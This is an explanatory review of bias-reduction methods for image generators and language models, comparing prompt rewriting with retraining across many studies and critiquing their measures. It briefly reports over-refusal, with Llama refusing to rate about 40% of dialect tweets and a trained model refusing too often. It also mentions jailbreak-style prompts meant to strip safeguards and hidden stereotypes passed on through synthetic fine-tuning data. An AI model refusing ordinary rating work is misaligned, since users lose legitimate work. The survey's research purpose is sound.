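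Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Connect*, developed a tool to predict such side effects. To see how correcting gender would affect the ages of musicians, for instance, it works like this:

1. Generate 48 images for each of three prompts: "a photo of a musician" and the same request for a male and a female musician.
2. Have a second model classify the apparent age of the person in each image.
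3. Test whether the ages differ between the male and female images by more than chance would explain.
4. If they do, combine the male and female images in equal numbers, as if a developer had corrected gender, and compare their ages with those in the original images.

The comparison uses a target distribution, which in the experiments is an equal share for every category:

sensitivity = (distance from target before) − (distance from target after)

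A negative number means correcting the first attribute made the second more skewed. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, balancing the gender of musicians skewed their ages.

The effect of ethnicity on the gender of athletes was −0.198, partly because the model depicted South Asian athletes mostly as men. Gender has two categories in this test, so its distance from an even split is |share of men − 0.5|. The result means that this distance grew by about 20 percentage points, as it would if the share of men rose from 60% to 80%. A rewriter that added random ethnicities to requests for athletes could cause such a shift without mentioning gender.

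Varying one attribute in a prompt can also have useful side effects on others. In images of librarians, people in informal clothes looked happy and those in formal clothes looked serious, so varying the clothes also varied the expressions. For salespeople, varying ethnicity produced a wider range of clothing than asking for different clothes did.

Shukla and colleagues checked the predictions against ITI-GEN, a correction method that learns additions to the prompt from reference images. They corrected eight attributes one at a time for 26 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 29.4% of cases, the correction moved another attribute further from its target. That figure includes even the smallest such changes, so some of the cases are probably noise from the limited number of images.

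Among the relationships that passed the significance test, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.70. The correlation ranged from 0.40 for pharmacists to nearly 1 for nurses, although the nurses' figure is based on only five relationships. The tool is accurate enough to help a developer anticipate likely side effects, but the finished product still needs to be tested.

Whether a side effect is harmful also depends on the target. The categories for disability were "fit", blind, wearing a hearing aid and using a wheelchair. If the target is equal shares, three-quarters of the doctors in the images should have one of the three disabilities, so a correction that moved the images closer to real hospitals could count as making them worse. Shukla and colleagues note that a developer could use real-world shares instead.

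*Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared simple prompts such as "a botanist" with prompts that named one attribute, such as "an Asian botanist", in eight newer image generators. It measured the skew only in the attributes that the prompt left open. Naming one attribute increased the skew in the others. For example, a request for a female civil engineer often produced a white woman with blonde hair. Longer and more detailed prompts increased the skew further.

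One remedy is to choose several attributes together, so that a request for an athlete sometimes becomes a request for a South Asian woman athlete. This works only if the image generator can follow a prompt with several additions at once. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, proposes InterMit, which instead uses the tool's estimates to correct several attributes in steps.

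### Specific additions and general instructions

Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, tested adding attributes to prompts as one of several ways to balance images of people. They wrote 2,000 prompts, many describing a whole scene, in ten areas including healthcare and criminal justice, and used half for testing. The table shows their bias scores for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, with lower scores meaning less bias.

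| Attribute | No correction | Attribute added to prompt | FairGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.734 | 0.508 | 0.231 |
| Race | 0.500 | 0.379 | 0.217 |
| Age | 0.894 | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| All three together | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.601 |

The researchers define the score as the average distance between a group's share of the images and its target share. With a target of one half, that distance can't exceed 0.5, but most of the scores are higher, so their scale is unclear. Comparisons between methods are still informative if every score uses the same scale.

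Kang and colleagues conclude that existing methods struggle with complex prompts. Their results support this for FairDiffusion, which shifts the model's internal signals in a fixed direction. It reduced gender bias by 34.5% on a simpler set of prompts about occupations but by only 2.7% on their new, more complex set. Adding attributes to the prompt, however, reduced gender bias more on the new set (31%) than on the simpler one (20%).

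The method handled several attributes at once poorly, so developers can't assume that additions that work separately will work together. Adding attributes to balance gender, race and age together raised the bias score by 12% with Stable Diffusion 2 and hardly changed it with the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Adding attributes also made the images fit the prompts less well. Even with gender alone, the measure of fit fell from 0.276 to 0.247 in Stable Diffusion 2.

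FairGen, the researchers' own method, goes further inside the model. Image generators of this type start with random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by an estimate of what is noise. FairGen has a language model write a male and a female version of the prompt. The difference between the noise estimates for the two versions gives a direction from one gender to the other, which FairGen uses to adjust the image:

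adjusted = γ × estimate(prompt) + (1 − γ) × d × [estimate(female version) − estimate(male version)]

Here γ sets the strength of the adjustment, and d is 1 to move toward a woman or −1 to move toward a man. FairGen makes the adjustment only in the middle quarter of the steps. Adjusting earlier had less effect on bias, because later steps partly undid the change, and adjusting later made the images match the prompt less well.

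To choose d, FairGen keeps a record of the people it has already generated for similar prompts. If most of its engineers have been men, it makes the next one a woman. This is more precise than choosing at random. If a rewriter tosses a coin for each of ten images and the model follows every instruction, the share of women will miss one half by 12 points on average, while alternating between men and women gives an exact split. A prompt rewriter could keep the same kind of record without access to the model's internal signals. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the record raises a privacy issue because it stores numerical representations of users' requests.

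Vaguer additions seem to reduce bias much less. Many recent image generators contain a language model that interprets the user's request according to hidden instructions (the system prompt). Park and colleagues tried changing either the request or these instructions, and scored the images for skew in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, from 0 (an even distribution) to 1 (maximum skew). The table gives results for the simplest prompts, which name only an occupation.

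| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Rewrite the user's request | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Remove the system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Use a fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Write a new system prompt for each request | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Rewriting the request made almost no difference, and the fixed instruction slightly increased the skew. One rewrite changed "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which describes the setting but doesn't specify the person's gender or race. Kang and colleagues' prompts named a particular gender or race for each image. This may be why their additions worked better, although the two studies used different models and measures.

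The most successful change in the table is Park and colleagues' own method, FairPro. The generator's language model identifies stereotypes that each request might invite, then writes a new system prompt that calls for variety only in what the user left open. This reduced the skew by 6% in Qwen-Image and 13% in SANA1.5, and increased total computation by 5% and 23%, respectively. The scores could not reach zero because ten images per prompt can't divide evenly among seven ethnic categories. Across all the prompts, the age score barely changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.958 in Qwen-Image and from 0.946 to 0.933 in SANA1.5.

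## Removing bias by changing the weights

Prompt rewriting leaves the bias in the weights. Retraining changes the weights themselves, so the correction goes wherever the model goes.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from what the developer wants. An ordinary loss has no term for bias, so a model that learns its training examples well will reproduce any effect of race or sex they contain. Methods for removing bias therefore change the loss, the examples or which weights training adjusts.

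### Penalizing differences between pairs

The most direct method puts the effect itself into the loss. The developer writes counterfactual pairs, x and x′, and trains the model to minimize

loss = task loss + λ × average of [score(x) − score(x′)]²

The task loss measures how well the model performs its task, and λ sets how much the difference within pairs matters. Because each pair's difference is squared, opposite effects on different applications add to the penalty instead of canceling.

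The task loss is necessary because a model that gave every applicant 50 points would have no difference to penalize. But it can also preserve some of the bias. Suppose the résumé scorer learned its 4-point deduction for group B names from past ratings, and the developer keeps those ratings as training examples. If the task loss is the average squared error, the total is lowest when the effect of the name is

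−4 / (1 + 4λ)

With λ = 1, the effect shrinks to −0.8 points. A larger λ brings it closer to zero but never all the way, because the old ratings still push it away from zero. Correcting the ratings too would remove this conflict.

The pairs determine which causal effect the training reduces. Training on pairs that differ only in the name reduces the name's 4-point effect and leaves the 12 points that come from experience. Pairs that also differed in experience would train the scorer to ignore experience, which few employers want. Likewise, training on product lists with the brand names exchanged would weaken a model's preference for famous names, including any part that reflects real knowledge of quality.

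### A test with two dialects

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested a version of this method on dialect. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English (AAVE), each paired with a version in Standard American English (SAE) that paid annotators had written to express the same intent. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, in six pairs of opposites:

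- intelligence and stupidity
- calmness and aggression
- sophistication and unsophistication
- politeness and rudeness
- articulation and incoherence
- determination and laziness

The models rated each tweet five times, and the researchers used the most common score. One format presented a single tweet, and the other presented both versions side by side. The researchers also repeated the tests with the dialect named in the prompt.

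When the models rated tweets separately, they scored SAE tweets higher on the positive traits and lower on the negative ones. Most of the gaps were small or moderate as measured by Cohen's d, the same kind of effect size as in the study of Japanese résumés. For articulation, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while for determination it was below 0.2.

Rating the tweets side by side generally widened the gaps. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%. The table gives average side-by-side scores for five of the traits, with SAE first and AAVE second.

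| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 2.80 / 2.22 | 1.84 / 3.24 |
| Stupidity | 1.17 / 1.86 | 1.69 / 2.08 | 1.96 / 2.81 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |

Of the 36 comparisons, only GPT-4o-mini's score for incoherence favored AAVE. Naming the dialects widened the side-by-side gaps further in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The printed prompt for that test puts the SAE tweet first, so some of the gap could come from the order of the tweets if the researchers never reversed it.

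The pairs also differ in ways other than dialect. In one example, the annotator changed "nite nite" to "Night night" and added the missing punctuation. A model that rated the original as less articulate may have reacted partly to the spelling, which a writer of either dialect could have used.

### What fine-tuning changed

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned only Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both tweets in each pair the same target score instead of penalizing the difference between them. The target was the score the model had given the SAE version on its own before fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training took an hour and used 1,376 examples, with 173 held back for testing.

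When the model rated tweets separately, fine-tuning reduced the effect size for about half of the traits and increased it for others. Which traits improved is unclear, because the researchers give three lists that don't agree. One list includes intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, and another includes them among those that got worse.

The improvement carried over poorly to the side-by-side format, where the effect size fell for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but rose for the other eight traits. This may be partly because every training example showed the model a single tweet, so the loss never penalized a difference between two tweets in the same prompt. An obvious next test is to add side-by-side training examples with equal target scores.

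Part of the apparent worsening may come from the measure, Cohen's d, which divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps. It rises if the average gap grows, but also if the gaps become more consistent. For example, if fine-tuning cut the average gap on a trait from 0.5 to 0.3 points and the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.5, d would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 even though the tweets' scores had become more similar. This could well have happened here, because the original Llama gave consistent scores across the five runs for only 5 to 27% of tweets, depending on the trait and dialect, and the researchers describe the fine-tuned model as more predictable. Reporting the average gap in points before and after fine-tuning would show whether it actually grew.

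Refusals also complicate the comparison. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused to rate 42% of the AAVE tweets and 39% of the SAE ones when given them separately. Afterwards it refused 5.5% and 2.9%. The researchers left refusals out of the scores, so the later averages include many tweets of a kind that the earlier ones excluded. If the model had mostly refused offensive tweets, including such tweets could change the gap for rudeness or aggression even if no individual score had changed. Separately, with 173 test pairs, an effect size near zero has a margin of error of about 0.15, which is enough to hide a small change or make one appear where there is none.

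For comparison, the researchers added two sentences to the original model's prompt, explaining that the same meaning can take different dialect forms and telling the model not to let dialect influence its evaluation. This instruction sometimes reduced bias more than fine-tuning did, but its effect varied more with the wording and from run to run. Kondapally and colleagues describe the instruction's side-by-side results as an improvement in one passage and as mixed in another.

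### Choosing the target score

The loss uses the SAE score as the target for both tweets, but other targets would also close the gap. If a model rates the SAE version 4 for articulation and the AAVE version 3, the developer could train it to give both a 4, both a 3, or both a 3.5. The researchers chose the SAE score because the original model's ratings of SAE were less negative, so the training mostly raises the ratings of AAVE instead of lowering those of SAE.

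They write that they don't mean to treat SAE as the norm, but acknowledge that the method makes one dialect the reference point. They also warn that equal scores may be a superficial fix if the model still treats Black language as inferior in other ways.

Some of the targets are also little better than guesses, because the SAE scores came from the same erratic model. And if an annotator's rewrite made a rude tweet milder, training teaches the model to overlook rudeness in the original. Ratings by people fluent in both dialects would avoid both problems, though they would cost more than an hour of computing. They would also let the developer check whether the two versions deserve the same score.

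### Preference training and users' names

Developers of chatbots usually finish training with reinforcement learning. People or other models compare possible answers, and a program learns from the comparisons to give each answer a reward. Further training then adjusts the weights to maximize something like

average reward − β × distance from the earlier model

where β limits how far the model can drift. Unlike the loss for pairs, this formula doesn't compare the answers that two different people would get. It reduces the effect of an attribute only if the same answer earns the highest reward for both.

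Retraining a model on ratings of single conversations could leave some biases in place. Suppose a chatbot advises a user named Mary to become a nurse and a user named John to become a doctor. A rater who sees only one of these conversations may find nothing wrong with the advice.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this effect remains in OpenAI's models. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, so the researchers took the first message of real chats and generated answers as if the user had a different name. A language model then judged whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. To allow for chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes, such as advising Mary to be a doctor and John a nurse. They tested six models on 66 common tasks.

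On random English prompts, fewer than 0.1% of pairs showed harmful gender stereotypes. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. When asked to write a story, GPT-3.5-turbo had an average rating above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. There were no significant differences in the quality of the answers. The judge's ratings matched those of human raters closely for gender but less well for race, so the results for race are less certain.

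Across four models and several tasks, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it. The comparison is between versions of the same model, so the difference is an effect of the training. But the training also made the models better at answering questions, which may account for much of the reduction. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini misunderstood the prompt "What is 44:4". It told "Melissa" about a ratio of adults to infants and "Anthony" about chromosomes. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. When a question has one correct answer and the model finds it, the user's name can't change that answer. Story writing has no correct answer, which may be why more bias remained there.

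Preference training has done less to reduce dialect bias. All three models that Kondapally and colleagues tested had already been trained to be helpful and harmless. They also cite earlier work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found human feedback largely ineffective against hidden dialect bias and sometimes counterproductive. One plausible reason is that a rater can recognize an openly sexist answer but has no reason to object to a score of 3 for articulation.

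### Subtracting a bias vector

Developers can also try to isolate the bias as a change in the weights and then reverse that change. They fine-tune a copy of the model on text full of a stereotype, subtract the original weights from the new ones, and call the result the bias vector, v. The corrected model is

new weights = original weights − λv

The method assumes that small changes to the weights have roughly proportional effects on the output. Suppose the biased training changes the effect of a group B name on a résumé score from −4 to −10. Adding v changed the effect by −6, so subtracting λv from the original weights should change it by about +6λ. Setting λ to 2/3 would bring the effect to zero, and setting it to 1 would overshoot to +2. The approximation gets worse as the changes get larger, so the developer has to measure the effect at several values of λ.

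The vector contains everything the copy learned from the biased text, including its topics and style. Subtracting it could make the model less likely to assume nurses are women, but also worse at writing about them. A developer can reduce this problem by training a second copy on similar text without the stereotype and subtracting only the difference between the two vectors.

### Changing only some of the weights

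Retraining the whole model risks damaging abilities unrelated to bias, so some methods first look for the parts of the model that matter. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, look for attention heads that promote a stereotype. (An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens.) Their method has four steps:

1. Add a new token for an invented country to the model's vocabulary. Train only that token, on 500 paragraphs that link the country to a stereotype such as always being late.
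2. Ask the model 100 questions about the invented country, and the same questions about real countries without that stereotype.
3. For each attention head, calculate how much more it raises the score of the stereotyped answer than that of the neutral one.
4. Switch off the heads with the largest differences by multiplying their output by zero.

Setting a head's output weights to zero would have the same effect, so the change can be permanent. Inventing a country gives a clear signal because the researchers know exactly which stereotype they put in. But the method depends on the same heads also carrying stereotypes about real countries. Islam and colleagues tested this by putting real country names into 92 prompts per stereotype. They report that the method reduced stereotypes about real nationalities, such as Italians being reckless drivers, and preserved the model's ability to answer questions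 and follow instructions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN DEBIAS*, take the opposite approach and strengthen the parts of a model that seem to resist bias. To find these parts, they use the BBQ benchmark's unanswerable questions, where the correct choice is "Can't answer". One question describes an interview in which Daniel and Susan both face hard math questions, and asks who is good at math.

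For each social category, the researchers collected ten questions that the model answered with a stereotype and ten that it answered correctly. They then measured how much each neuron (here, one column of the weights that an attention head uses) mattered to each question by setting the neuron to zero and seeing how much its layer's output changed. They wanted neurons that responded similarly to questions with the same outcome and differently to questions with different outcomes.

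If w is the average distance between responses with the same outcome and b the average distance between responses with different outcomes, their formula for one response simplifies to

score = ln(1 + e^((b − w)/τ))

where τ is a constant. Zhang and colleagues select the neurons with the lowest scores. But this score rises as b gets larger and w gets smaller, so as printed, the rule selects the opposite of what they want. A minus sign may simply be missing from the published formula. The experiments on the selected neurons are still valid whatever rule the code used, but the explanation of why those neurons matter depends on which it was.

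Switching off the selected neurons, which make up less than 2% of the model's parameters, cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 76% to 3%. The other two models did about as badly. Switching off random neurons reduced accuracy by only about a tenth.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these neurons are responsible for "self-debiasing". A simpler explanation is that they help the model recognize when a question has no answer. The accuracy score counts any choice of person as wrong, even one that goes against the stereotype, so a model that could no longer answer "Can't answer" would also score close to zero. Switching off the neurons also reduced performance on other tasks by about a third. Comparing how often the altered models chose Daniel with how often they chose Susan would help to separate the two explanations.

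The researchers then trained only these neurons, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They included answerable questions because the model had learned to refuse too often in preliminary tests without them. Accuracy on new unanswerable questions rose to 97–98% in all three models, but LoRA and training neurons chosen only for their large weights did about as well, so the training examples seem to matter more on this test than the choice of neurons. Training the selected neurons had a clearer advantage in two of the three models on prompts written to persuade the model to drop its safeguards. The researchers did not test training random neurons, which would show how much the selection contributes.

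This training indirectly removes the difference between the model's answers to a question about Susan and the same question about Daniel, because "Can't answer" is right for both. It doesn't penalize the difference itself. A résumé scorer can't decline to answer, since it has to give every applicant a number, so success on BBQ is weak evidence that the method would reduce the effect of a name on a score.

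### Training image generators

For a request that doesn't mention gender, such as one for a firefighter, the loss has to act on the mix of images. A classifier can estimate the probability that each generated person is a man, and the developer can add a penalty such as

penalty = [average probability of a man − target share]²

This reduces the skew but not the effect of an attribute in the prompt. It also has a loophole, because ten faces whose gender the classifier can't determine would meet a target of one half just as five men and five women would. A workable method has to assign each image a gender to move toward, much as FairGen does when it generates images.

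Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, include a similar penalty while training a generator. Their target is the average in the real data:

penalty = ‖average group statistics of generated images − average group statistics of real images‖²

They report that training with a penalty for bias reduced the disparity between groups by 41%. However, if 80% of the firefighters in the training photographs are men, the penalty is lowest when 80% of the generated firefighters are men. The penalty can therefore stop a model from exaggerating an imbalance in its data, but not from reproducing it. A developer who wants equal shares of men and women has to put that target into the penalty's formula.

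Retraining only on prompts about modern occupations could repeat Google's errors with historical images. The training set therefore also needs prompts for which the original output was right, with a penalty for changing that output.

### Building the causal diagram into the model

In most models, no particular weight corresponds to an arrow in a causal diagram. Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues designed a generator, *DECAF* (2021), in which each arrow corresponds to a specific part of the model. It produces tables of records about fictional people, such as census records, for training other models.

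The generator has a separate network for each column of the table. Each network takes the column's causes in the diagram, plus random noise, and produces a value:

income = G(gender, education, other causes, noise)

The networks run in causal order, so gender comes before education and education before income. During training, another network classifies records as real or fictional, and the generator improves until that network can no longer distinguish them. At this stage, the fictional data contain the same bias as the real data.

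To cut the arrow from gender to income, the user gives the income network a substitute value for gender. A woman's record still describes her as a woman, but the network generates her income as if she were a man, or as if her gender had been drawn at random. This requires no retraining, so one trained generator can produce data for different definitions of fairness.

The choice of substitute affects the level of the outcome but not necessarily the gap between groups. In the résumé example, scoring everyone under a group A name would produce averages of 61 for group A and 49 for group B. Drawing the names at random, half from each group, would produce 59 and 47. The gap is 12 points in both cases, all of it due to experience.

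Van Breugel and colleagues tested the generator on US census records, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained a classifier on each set of fictional data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then measured its accuracy using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Arrows cut | Effect of changing only gender | Gap between men and women | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
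| None | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.781 |
| Direct arrow | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.765 |
| All except paths through accepted factors | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.769 |
| All arrows that link gender to income | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.672 |

Cutting the direct arrow nearly eliminated the direct effect and removed almost three-quarters of the gap, with little loss of accuracy. Removing the last 5 points of the gap reduced accuracy much more, because the classifier could no longer use anything correlated with gender. Part of that loss is inevitable, since the test measured accuracy on the original, biased records. Removing bias improved the predictions in a second experiment, where the researchers added bias to credit data and measured accuracy against the unaltered data.

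The guarantees depend on the diagram. Van Breugel and colleagues assume that no unmeasured factor affects two of the columns, although they discuss extensions. If the diagram leaves out a variable that carries an effect of gender, the user can't cut that variable's arrows. They note that the method would be harder to apply to images, partly because a trait such as skin color isn't a single column. Text has the same problem, because a person's gender can appear in any sentence.

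### Whether the correction lasts

Changing a model's weights again can undo an earlier bias correction. Companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents, usually with a loss that doesn't penalize bias, so nothing in that training preserves the correction.

Zhang and colleagues, who were studying a different problem, retrained all the weights of their models on BBQ. Accuracy on that benchmark approached 100%, but scores on tests of general ability fell from 70–75% to about 30%. Narrow training can thus overwrite abilities that the new examples don't exercise, possibly including the ability to treat people equally.

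Measuring durability requires a control, because the later training may change the bias by itself. The tester gives the same further training to a corrected copy of the model and an uncorrected one, and compares the difference between them before and after:

share retained = (difference between copies afterwards) / (difference between copies before)

Suppose the effect of a name is −4 in the original model and −0.5 in the corrected one, a difference of 3.5 points. After both are trained to summarize contracts, the effects are −4.4 and −2.65. The difference is now 1.75 points, so half of the correction has survived. Without the uncorrected copy, the tester would know that the effect had grown by 2.15 points but not how much of that growth this training would have caused anyway.

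Later training can also add new bias to a model. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) reported that fine-tuning on harmless-looking text from a biased model can pass on specific stereotypes, even if none of the text mentions the group concerned. This happened in all three model families tested, and the models mostly kept their general abilities, so an ordinary performance test might not reveal the change. The paper suggests a statistical method of screening the text, but it detects only some of the contamination.

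Reading or filtering the training text is therefore not enough, and a developer has to repeat the counterfactual tests on the finished model. OpenAI still does this for new releases. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 lists a first-person fairness evaluation.

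## Comparing the two routes and choosing between them

To choose between adding a prompt and retraining the model, a developer needs to know how the two compare on the same models and questions. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. Of the seven earlier studies it lists, only three included both kinds of remedy, and none of those evaluated the answers a user would read.

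Four of the methods in the benchmark change the input:

- Self-Awareness adds a warning about a type of bias to the question.
- Self-Reflection asks the model to recheck its first answer, remove any bias and answer again.
- Self-Help has the model rewrite the question so that it won't invite a biased answer, then asks the new version in a fresh conversation.
- Chain-of-thought asks the model to reason step by step about how to avoid the bias.

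The other four change the weights:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers that go against a stereotype.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, so that it favors the one that goes against the stereotype.
- Safe RLHF is reinforcement learning with a reward for helpful answers and a penalty for harmful ones.
- Task Vector subtracts a bias vector from the weights, as in the previous section.

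### Results on two sets of questions

Xu and colleagues tested seven models on 15,678 unanswerable questions from BBQ. In one question, a jogger and a wheelchair user share an office, and the model has to say who is productive. The prompt named only these two people and asked the model to choose one, but the model could still decline. The score is

Bias-Free Score = (answers against the stereotype + "unknown" answers) / all answers

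They also used FairMT-Bench, a set of 10,195 conversations with five turns each, and measured the share of final answers that were unbiased. The table gives the average scores, in percent, for the prompting and training methods.

| Model | BBQ: start | Prompting | Training | FairMT: start | Prompting | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 | 78.4 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 86.4 | 83.5 |
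| Mistral 7B | 81.2 | 91.8 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 91.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3 | 68.3 | 47.8 | 58.8 | 85.1 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 53.9 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 66.6 | 86.3 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 46.8 | 76.6 | 49.0 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 80.8 | 44.5 | 79.9 | 93.5 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.9 | 80.1 | – | 66.3 | 89.7 | – |

Prompting did better in every model where the researchers tried both, and some models scored lower after training than before it. (One of the training scores is uncertain. The researchers' main table gives 81.2 for Mistral after supervised fine-tuning and another gives 41.2, which would lower that model's training average on BBQ to 66.1.)

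The methods behind these averages differ widely. Task Vector raised Llama's BBQ score to 82.8, about level with Self-Reflection and chain-of-thought. But it lowered the model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 85.4% to 62.8%. On COPA, where the model picks the likelier of two causes or effects, accuracy fell from 94% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The other three training methods barely changed these abilities. Xu and colleagues subtracted the whole bias vector, so scaling it down first might have done less damage.

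The best method also depended on the test. Self-Help gave Llama its highest BBQ score, 95.5, but added only 2 points on FairMT-Bench, where it had to rewrite long conversations and sometimes changed their meaning. Safe RLHF was the worst training method for Llama on BBQ but the best on FairMT-Bench. The FairMT-Bench scores are less reliable as a measure of bias, because two of the three judges were general detectors of unsafe or toxic text. Both could pass a politely worded stereotype and outvote the judge that checked for bias. Still, the combined verdicts matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time.

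Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on five sizes of Qwen2.5. Prompting worked better as the models got larger, while the effect of training stayed about the same. The scores also varied more between prompting methods than between training methods, so a developer who chooses prompting has more to gain from testing several methods.

### What the score rewards

The score treats an answer against the stereotype as unbiased, although it may be just as much an effect of the group. Take the jogger and the wheelchair user, and swap their descriptions while leaving everything else the same. If the model always follows the stereotype, each person's chance of being called productive changes by 100 points. If it always goes against the stereotype, the chance changes by 100 points in the other direction. The group effect is therefore

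effect = share of stereotyped answers − share of answers against the stereotype

Here are four imaginary models, each answering 100 questions:

| Behavior | Stereotyped | Against stereotype | Unknown | Bias-Free Score | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always goes against the stereotype | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
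| Always follows the stereotype | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +100 |

The second model has a perfect score and the largest possible group effect. The coin-tosser ignores the groups and scores only 50.

This also matters for the real results. The next table breaks down Llama's answers on BBQ. It omits supervised fine-tuning, which scored 52.1, because the researchers' tables give inconsistent breakdowns of those answers.

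| Method | Stereotyped | Against stereotype | Unknown | Score | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 27.8 | 24.6 | 52.4 | +19.8 |
| Self-Awareness | 47.5 | 30.5 | 22.1 | 52.6 | +17.0 |
| Self-Reflection | 17.3 | 16.5 | 66.2 | 82.7 | +0.9 |
| Self-Help | 4.5 | 2.4 | 93.2 | 95.5 | +2.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 17.2 | 12.6 | 70.3 | 82.8 | +4.6 |
| DPO | 41.4 | 21.3 | 37.3 | 58.6 | +20.1 |
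| Task Vector | 17.2 | 10.4 | 72.4 | 82.8 | +6.8 |
| Safe RLHF | 53.9 | 29.8 | 16.3 | 46.1 | +24.1 |

DPO raised the score by 6 points without reducing the group effect. The model declined more often, but when it chose a person, it followed the stereotype more consistently. Self-Reflection raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 46.9 to 79.2 but moved the group effect from +25.9 to −14.9. This replaced one preference with another, which an employer wouldn't want.

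Xu and colleagues defend their score by arguing that, when the facts don't settle a question, an answer against the stereotype is as acceptable as no answer. The score exaggerates the success of some methods, but they also report results using BBQ's original measure, which counts answers for and against the stereotype equally. Prompting still does better than training in all six models. For Qwen3 8B, the average group effect falls from about 24 points to 7 with prompting and 23 with training.

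### Whether training had a fair chance

The test was harder for the training methods than for the prompts, because all of them except Safe RLHF trained on examples from a different dataset, StereoSet. StereoSet covers race, gender, profession and religion, while BBQ's questions also cover age, disability, nationality and more. The formats also differ. In a typical StereoSet example, a physicist is getting ready for work, and the preferred continuation describes her as a young woman with perfect vision.

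DPO learns from such examples by minimizing

loss = −ln σ(β × [(gain in log-probability of the preferred answer) − (gain in log-probability of the rejected answer)])

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and the gains are relative to the model before training. Neither answer in a StereoSet pair is "unknown", so nothing in this loss directly teaches the model to decline. The prompts, by contrast, named the type of bias that each BBQ question was testing.

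Training does much better when the examples resemble the test. In *I CAN DEBIAS*, models trained on BBQ questions correctly answered nearly all the new unanswerable ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompting worked better because models give more weight to the prompt than to what they learned in training. That may be part of the reason, but their experiment can't separate this effect from that of the mismatch between the training examples and the test.

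*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent comparison with somewhat larger models. It adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model recognizes a stereotype, imagines somebody who contradicts it and adds details about that person. For the stereotype that women are too emotional to lead, the example is Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand.

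The researchers applied these techniques by fine-tuning, by adding an example to the prompt, or by having the model revise its first answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on five bias benchmarks, against eleven existing methods. They measured bias as the distance from an unbiased result in either direction, which avoids the main flaw in the Bias-Free Score. Revision alone ranked best in the two larger models, and revision combined with fine-tuning ranked best in the smallest. Fine-tuning alone helped only modestly. Some of the existing methods also achieved low bias, but they made the models' reasoning much worse.

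This result supports prompting, but the training it was compared with was again light, with 600 examples and 90 steps. The ranking is also an average over benchmarks, so it doesn't show how large the differences were. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only have become better at producing answers in the form the benchmarks reward.

Neither study included the strongest current models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 performed much like its earlier models on prompts about bias, but that result doesn't separate the effects of prompts from those of training. Outsiders usually can't retrain such models freely, so the companies that own them would have to do a full comparison. If the trend in Qwen2.5 continued, prompting would have an even larger advantage in these models, but five sizes of one older model are weak evidence for that.

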